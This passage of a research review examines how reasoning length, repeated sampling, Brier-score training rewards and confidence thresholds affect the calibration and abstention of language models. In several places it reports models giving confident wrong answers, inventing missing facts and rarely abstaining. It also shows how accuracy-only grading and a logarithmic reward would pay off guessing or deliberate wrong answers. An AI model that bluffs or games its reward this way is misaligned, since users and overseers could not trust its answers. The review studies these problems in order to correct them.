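Hiremath and Hiremath's figures mostly contradict their paper's title. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while its average confidence rose only from 95% to 98%, so its overconfidence halved. Overconfidence rose only between light and medium reasoning, from 25 to 34 points. They also report a calibration error of 0.015 for heavy reasoning, but this can't be right if it describes the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245. Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and the model may be less likely to give a figure when it is unsure. These problems make the study weak evidence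 for either side.

### Why the results differ

Some of the studies measured something other than a model's confidence in its own answer. Lacombe and colleagues took sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and had Gemini guess them. "Overconfident" here means Gemini's guesses were higher on average than the real labels. A model could overrate the scientists' certainty and still be suitably unsure of its own guesses.

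The decline wasn't steady either. Gemini guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without thinking, a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. The overconfidence of 21.3% was measured with 384 tokens.

Guan and colleagues compared confidence with the share of solutions found, which differs from the usual sense of calibration. A model that knows it has found only half of the timetables should give its list a 0% chance of being complete, but under their measure the best confidence is 50%. Their results still show that longer reasoning made the models less likely to express high confidence in a short list.

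Another possible explanation is that reasoning helps when computation can settle the question, but not when the model lacks a fact. The contrast that Mei and colleagues found between science problems and obscure facts fits this, as do the results in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level, and overall this rate did not change significantly with effort. Giving Gemini a search engine raised the accuracy of its climate guesses from 45.0% to 88.3%, although a search may simply have found the report with the label still in it.

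But in the largest set of comparisons, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration on factual questions even when it didn't make the models more accurate. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. It answered correctly, with Cleisthenes, whenever they interrupted its reasoning, but its confidence fell when the reasoning turned to Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but recalling a fact is partly a computation, and reasoning can reveal whether that computation produces one clear answer or several plausible ones.

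Whether longer reasoning makes the answers more accurate is a better predictor of its effect on calibration. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident whatever the question. If more reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 71%, its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.19, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models that Mei and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this. Their confidence was typically above 85% on the harder benchmarks, and for three of the four models, calibration error fell almost in step as accuracy rose across benchmarks. On the science problems, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points. On the obscure facts, it raised accuracy only a little, and growing confidence made calibration worse. The results on Hiremath and Hiremath's trick questions follow the same pattern.

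Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level. From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. A rise like this could occur even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model assigns 50% confidence to every answer at low effort and gets 50% right, then assigns 80% to every answer at high effort and gets 80% right. Its confidence on the questions it always gets wrong has risen by 30 points. This shows poor discrimination, because the extra reasoning did not help the model distinguish its remaining errors from its correct answers.

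Differences in training between models can't explain the disagreement. The positive studies mostly compared different models, and a reasoning model's training may change how it reports confidence as well as how long it thinks, but Yoon and colleagues also found improvements within single models. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 when it stated its confidence in words alone. Three ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

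It may matter more whether the reasoning ends naturally or has its length set from outside. Yoon and colleagues stopped chains after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily along the chain while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But when the researchers added "Wait" after a chain's natural end to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve further. The studies that found harm from longer reasoning all controlled its amount through a budget, an effort level or an instruction. No study assigned lengths at random while keeping the questions and the form of the confidence report the same, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

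It is also unclear which part of the reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues had another model rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains to keep only the steps that supported the final answer. Calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. They conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking cause most of the improvement. However, a chain that contains only support for the answer could itself raise confidence, even if exploring had no other benefit.

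Removing only expressions of doubt such as "maybe" raised the error to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The phrases therefore affected the level of the model's confidence more than how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that certain expressions make a model overconfident, and that suppressing them improves calibration without reducing performance. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training models to think made them admit uncertainty more often, but these admissions often failed to predict whether the answer was right.

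The way researchers ask for confidence has a large effect. Yoon and colleagues repeated their test, asking for a number, such as 0.95, instead of one of the ten labelled ranges. The table gives calibration errors on NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions, with the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

| Model family | Ten labelled ranges | Bare number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (R1-Distill version) | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
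| GLM-4 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 |

With bare numbers, the reasoning models' advantage in calibration vanished for Qwen and reversed for GLM. The reasoning models still had higher AUROC in all three families, and they remained better calibrated on the easier TriviaQA. So a change in the form of the answer can matter as much as the reasoning. The wording of the request seems less important, since Mei and colleagues found little difference between four ways of prompting reasoning models.

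The two explanations that best fit the data are therefore that the studies measured different things in different formats, and that reasoning improves calibration most reliably where it also improves accuracy. Missing facts explain some of the cases where reasoning made calibration worse, but the TriviaQA results rule them out as a general explanation.

### Confidence from several attempts

A developer can also use extra computation to run the model again and see whether it gives the same answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It compares three scores for the most common answer:

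stated confidence = average confidence among the attempts that gave this answer
agreement = share of all attempts that gave this answer
combined score = ½ × stated confidence + ½ × agreement

Suppose two attempts give the same answer with 90% and 80% confidence. The combined score is ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 1 = 0.925. If they give different answers, the tie is broken at random. An answer with 90% confidence then gets ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.70.

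The table shows the average AUROC of each score.

| Subject | Stated, one attempt | Stated, two | Agreement, two | Combined, two | Stated, eight | Combined, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.770 |

In every subject, two attempts with the combined score did better than eight attempts with stated confidence alone. This is partly because agreement between two attempts can only be 50% or 100%, so stated confidence is needed to rank the questions within each of those two groups. Agreement and stated confidence were also least correlated when there were few attempts, so each added information the other lacked. The exact weights used to combine them made little difference.

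The average AUROC gain of 13 points across the three mathematics tasks is uncertain because much of it comes from AIME, which had only 60 problems and where AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. The gains on the two larger tasks averaged about 8 points, which is closer to the 6-point gain in the other subjects.

These results measure discrimination, or how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so a combined score of 0.925 doesn't mean a 92.5% chance of being right. Agreement between attempts also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Still, a second attempt seems a better way to improve a confidence estimate than forcing a finished chain of reasoning to continue, although nobody has compared the two directly.

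The average probability a model gave to the tokens it wrote can serve as a confidence score that needs only one attempt. But *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of the signal in such scores comes from the length of the chain of reasoning. Since failed attempts tend to run long, a developer could get much of the same information by counting tokens.

### Training models to report accurate confidence

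Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets a higher average reward than answering "I don't know". The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in this training corrects a model that always gives its confidence as 100%.

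Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract its Brier score from the reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the Brier score averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]
= p² − (q − p)²

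Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence is the true probability. That highest score is p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.20 if it is 100%. An alternative answer with a 30% chance scores at most 0.09 on average.

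The Brier score works here partly because it is bounded. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. With that score, a model that honestly says 60% expects to earn

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.07

It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

As a side effect, the Brier term weakens the reward for improving on hard questions. When only correctness counts, raising the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points is always worth 0.10. With the Brier term, going from 10% to 20% is worth 0.03, and going from 80% to 90% is worth 0.17.

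Damani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows results on this task and averages over six datasets the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
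|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its calibration error and AUROC were the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely changed accuracy. Calibration also improved on other datasets, though an error of 0.21 is still large. A separate judging model did almost as well on the original task, but it requires training and running a second large model, and it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones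 on the other datasets.

In this task, much of the uncertainty was empirical, because reasoning could not restore a missing paragraph. Mathematics is a better test of computational uncertainty, and there the method reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports results for the same reward on harder competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, calibration error fell from 0.53 before training to 0.22 after, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.8%. That paper's own method trains confidence separately from reasoning, so that improving one needn't interfere with the other.

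Several other papers from 2026 try to fix a practical weakness of the Brier reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training for calibration, models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 95% confidence gives an average reward of −0.14, while 90% gives −0.09 and 40% gives 0.16. A model that only states 90% or 95% will learn to favor 90% and may never try 40%.

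*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this clustering persists throughout training. Its remedy is to show the model examples with confidence figures spread across the whole range before reinforcement learning begins. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead computes confidence inside the model, so training can adjust it smoothly without waiting for the model to write a better number. It reports higher accuracy and better calibration than competing methods in mathematics and programming. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

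*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence before and after thinking. The first estimate should match how often the model succeeds over several attempts at the question, and the second should predict whether the particular answer is right. Training on both improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the reasoning changed the model's confidence on each question.

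## When to give no answer

A system that stops computing still has to decide whether to give the answer it has. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and silence earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero when p × (1 + k) is greater than k, so the system should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess is better than giving no answer. The threshold rises to 50% when the penalty k is 1, 90% when k is 9, and about 95% when k is 20. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, for automatic recognition systems. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite his paper as a source of the classic method of penalizing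 errors to control abstention.

Silence can also do harm, for example when the user has to act immediately with or without advice. If silence results in a loss of s, the threshold for answering falls to (k − s)/(1 + k). With k = 3 and s = 1, the threshold is 50% instead of 75%.

The rule compares answering now with never answering. A system that can keep computing has a third option, which is to compute more and then decide whether to answer. Giving no answer is therefore the best choice only if p is below the threshold and more computation isn't worthwhile.

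Suppose the penalty k for a wrong answer is 9, and a system has barely begun a long multiplication, so an answer now would have a 5% chance of being right. Finishing raises that chance to 98% but uses computation valued at 0.02. The finished answer is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80, so continuing is worth 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. A system that gave no answer because of the 5% would forgo that 0.78.

It can be right to keep working even when the system will probably give no answer. Suppose another hour on a hard problem has a 30% chance of producing an answer that is 98% likely to be right, and otherwise produces nothing worth reporting. Such an answer has an expected score of 0.80, so the hour is worth 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 before subtracting a penalty for the time used. If that penalty is less than 0.24, the system should keep working, even though it has only about a 29% chance of finishing with a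 right answer. The 90% threshold applies to an answer the system is about to give, not to the decision to keep working.

### Three reasons for not answering

Sometimes the system lacks facts that no computation could supply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. The system can give a useful reply by asking for the weight, and can add that the dose in milligrams is five times the weight in kilograms. If the missing fact is public, the system can look it up. Sometimes nobody knows the fact. Ren and colleagues had models predict outcomes for people described in tables of data, where two people with identical entries can have different outcomes. The most useful reply to such a question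 is a probability.

Other questions have answers that would take too much computation to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to decrypt a message without the key. The encrypted text may determine the message, and a program could find it by trying every key. With 128-bit keys and a trillion attempts per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years. A useful reply explains that decryption would take too much computation, estimates how much, and suggests an easier route, such as looking for the key. Many cases are less extreme. If a simulation would take a day on rented computers, the system should state the price and offer to run it, because the user knows better than the system what the result is worth.

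The system may also not have worked out the answer yet. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, reliably got the right answer, one, by spelling out the word. "I don't know" would be a poor reply here, since a few hundred more tokens are enough to find the answer. If a time or token limit forces the system to stop, it should report what it has established and how likely its current answer is to be right, and offer to continue. It can also pass its partial work to a stronger model, or to a person if a mistake would be serious.

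A confidence of 20% looks the same in all these cases, so the reply has to state the reason for it. That reason can be hard to identify. One category in AbstentionBench contains questions that have no documented, commonly accepted answer. The Riemann hypothesis would have fit that description until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge obtained the proof that Aaronson reported. A question in this category may therefore need only more computation.

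### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This makes k zero, so abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove this by noting that "I don't know" always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing a date scores slightly more on average than not answering. If a wrong answer loses one point (k = 1), guessing loses almost a full point on average.

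They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" may score lower than a response containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the paper argues that the scores encourage models to keep guessing even when a developer also runs a separate test for false statements.

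Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but under the rule with a penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8% of the credit for a right one.

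Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) In February 2026, they tried such instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still abstained far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by always replying "I don't know".

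Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded until then on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience, at 57%. But when a question went beyond its knowledge, it gave a confident wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. The benchmark asks factual questions, so it mostly tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know a fact, and reveals little about how it handles unfinished computation.

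### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that had changed since the model's training. They made some of the questions from standard mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

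In a test of 20 models, size made almost no difference to how often the Llama models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, abstained when they should. Two models with reasoning training abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which they had trained.

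Giving the reasoning models a larger token budget made them more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, abstention either didn't improve or got worse, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often invented the missing information and calculated an answer from it. Their reasoning chains contained more expressions of uncertainty, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

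How answers are graded during training could explain this. In one family of models with a released version from each training stage, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. One possible remedy is to also score the model's stated confidence during training, as Damani and colleagues tried. Another, which needs no further training, is a system prompt describing when the model shouldn't answer. Such a prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstention.

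The evidence on reasoning training comes mainly from two pairs of open models released by early 2025, so the 24% figure may not apply to current models.

### Compute budgets and confidence thresholds

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) studied questions that computation can settle. They tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they forced an answer at the limit. The system then gave the answer only if the model's probability for the answer's tokens was above a threshold, which they set at 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

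With no threshold, accuracy rose with the budget. With a high threshold, the system answered few questions on a small budget and more on a large one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered sometimes fell. A system can still score higher when its accuracy falls, depending on k, the penalty for each wrong answer. Suppose it answers five questions, all correctly, and with more computation answers 15, of which 13 are right. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 87%. Its score rises from 5 to 11 if k is 1, but falls from 5 to −27 if k is 20.

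The models' average confidence in their correct answers also rose with the budget, even as they found more correct answers. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, both models scored much higher with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered every question. Their accuracy was similar when they answered everything, but with the threshold, DeepSeek's R1-32B scored much higher than s1-32B at large budgets.

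For k = 1 the formula gives a threshold of 50%, not 95%. Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 95% is the best threshold, and a high threshold may partly make up for token probabilities that are too high. Thirty problems are too few to determine the best value. Their score also doesn't penalize compute, so they didn't test when continuing is worth the extra compute.

These results seem to conflict with AbstentionBench, where more reasoning didn't help, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. A model can solve an AIME problem with more computation, but it can't work out a missing fact such as a dog's weight. The studies also handled abstention differently. Jurayj and colleagues applied an outside threshold to the model's probabilities, while Kirichenko and colleagues looked for uncertainty expressed in the model's response. Neither study tried an outside threshold on questions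 with missing facts.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of k/(1 + k) works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. In Barkan and colleagues' contract game, models made roughly rational choices given their forecasts but still took on too many tasks they couldn't do. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful if they tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ren and colleagues measured this in older models and found AUROCs from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9, usually higher on tasks the model did well. When the ranking is good, a developer can choose a cut-off from past results without treating the scores as probabilities.

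In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score passes a cut-off. Developers judge the system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and by its error rate on those questions. A cut-off may give few errors on a small sample by luck, so statisticians have developed ways to account for this.

One of them is conformal risk control. The developer runs the system on n questions with known answers and counts wrong answers at each cut-off, treating silence as harmless. To keep wrong answers to a share α of all questions, the developer takes the loosest cut-off for which

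(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. With 999 questions and α = 5%, the cut-off may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible samples of questions. This limit is a share of all questions, including those left unanswered, so a system that answered only a tenth of them could meet it even if half its answers were wrong.

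Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter. A related method, Learn-Then-Test, does not require this and can enforce several requirements at once. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies it to a small model on a local device that can hand decisions to a larger model in the cloud. The system uses one cut-off to end the reasoning when a probe of the small model's activations indicates that its intended action has settled. It uses a second to hand the decision to the larger model if the action's token probabilities then show too much uncertainty.

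In one test, the system wrote short Python programs. It had to solve at least 69% of the problems and hand over at most 70%. The procedure was:

1. Fix a list of 45 pairs of cut-offs in advance.
2. Run the system with each pair on 154 calibration problems.
3. For each pair, calculate how likely a system that really solves only 69% would be to do at least this well by luck.
4. Make a similar calculation for the limit on handing over.
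5. Keep the pairs for which both figures are below 0.10 ÷ 45 = 0.0022.
6. Among those, choose the pair that uses the fewest reasoning tokens.

Dividing by 45 is necessary because, among so many pairs, a bad one could easily pass by luck. With this correction, the chance that the chosen pair violates either requirement is at most 10%.

In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, the chosen pair solved 123 of the 154 problems. The probability of doing this well by luck was 0.0018, so the pair passed, but 122 would have been too few. The small model alone, reasoning at full length, solved 119. The probability of doing that well by luck was 0.013, so it failed. To guarantee 69%, the system therefore had to reach 80% on the calibration problems. A larger calibration set would reduce this margin.

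Over 50 random divisions of the data, the system solved an average of 71.4% of new problems and handed 35% to the larger model. The small model used 422 reasoning tokens per problem. When it reasoned at full length without help, it solved 71.9% and used 1,183 tokens per problem. Here the system reduced computation on the device without solving more problems, and the 422 tokens don't include the larger model's work.

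If no pair passes, the system falls back on the small model alone. This stays within the limit on handing over but gives no guarantee about success. In the worked example, the small model alone had failed the same test.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration problems and future problems are independent draws from the same distribution. If users start asking harder questions, or the developer updates the model, the guarantee no longer holds, and the procedure does not detect the change. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because 154 variations on a few exercises contain much less evidence than 154 separate problems. Even when the assumption is true, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A 5% error rate could consist of 1% on nine tenths of the questions and 41% on the hardest tenth, so a user who asks only those hard questions would face the higher rate.

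### Does abstention make systems less useful?

Avoiding errors is easy if usefulness doesn't matter. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never makes a false statement, but few people would want it as an assistant.

They measured the trade-off in real models by adding a simple safeguard to the four models they tested in 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention a penalty. The last column shows the ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers avoided.

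| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The objection is partly right, since every model lost some right answers. But leaving aside the extra computation, the safeguard is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

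When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score, even when the penalty was zero. But with no penalty, the system never abstained and only chose the better of two answers, so that result doesn't show that a system can abstain without lowering its score.

Some models lose few right answers by not answering when unsure. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess whenever it was unsure, the share of questions it answered rose from 36.8% to 98.5%. The share it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, while the share it got wrong rose by 56. Roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so giving no answer was the better choice for any k above about 0.1.

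More capable models will need to withhold an answer less often. However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable no matter how well a model searches or reasons.

A harder problem is that the right threshold depends on the user. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would harm them. One solution is to give the answer with a probability and let users apply their own thresholds. Kalai and colleagues reply that some users ignore such warnings, and that withholding a doubtful answer may serve those users better. The solution also requires the probabilities to be calibrated. A user for whom k is 3 should reject an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, but will accept it if the system reports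 90%.

When a stronger model is available, handing problems to it can avoid losing right answers. Farzaneh and Simeone compared their small and large models on 1,300 grade-school math problems. The small one solved 84.5% and the large one 90.2%. On 147 problems only the large model was right, and on 73 only the small one was. Handing over every problem would lose those 73, while handing over only the 147 would raise the share solved to 95.8%. A low confidence score alone can't identify the 147, because the small model may also be unsure of problems that the large one gets wrong.
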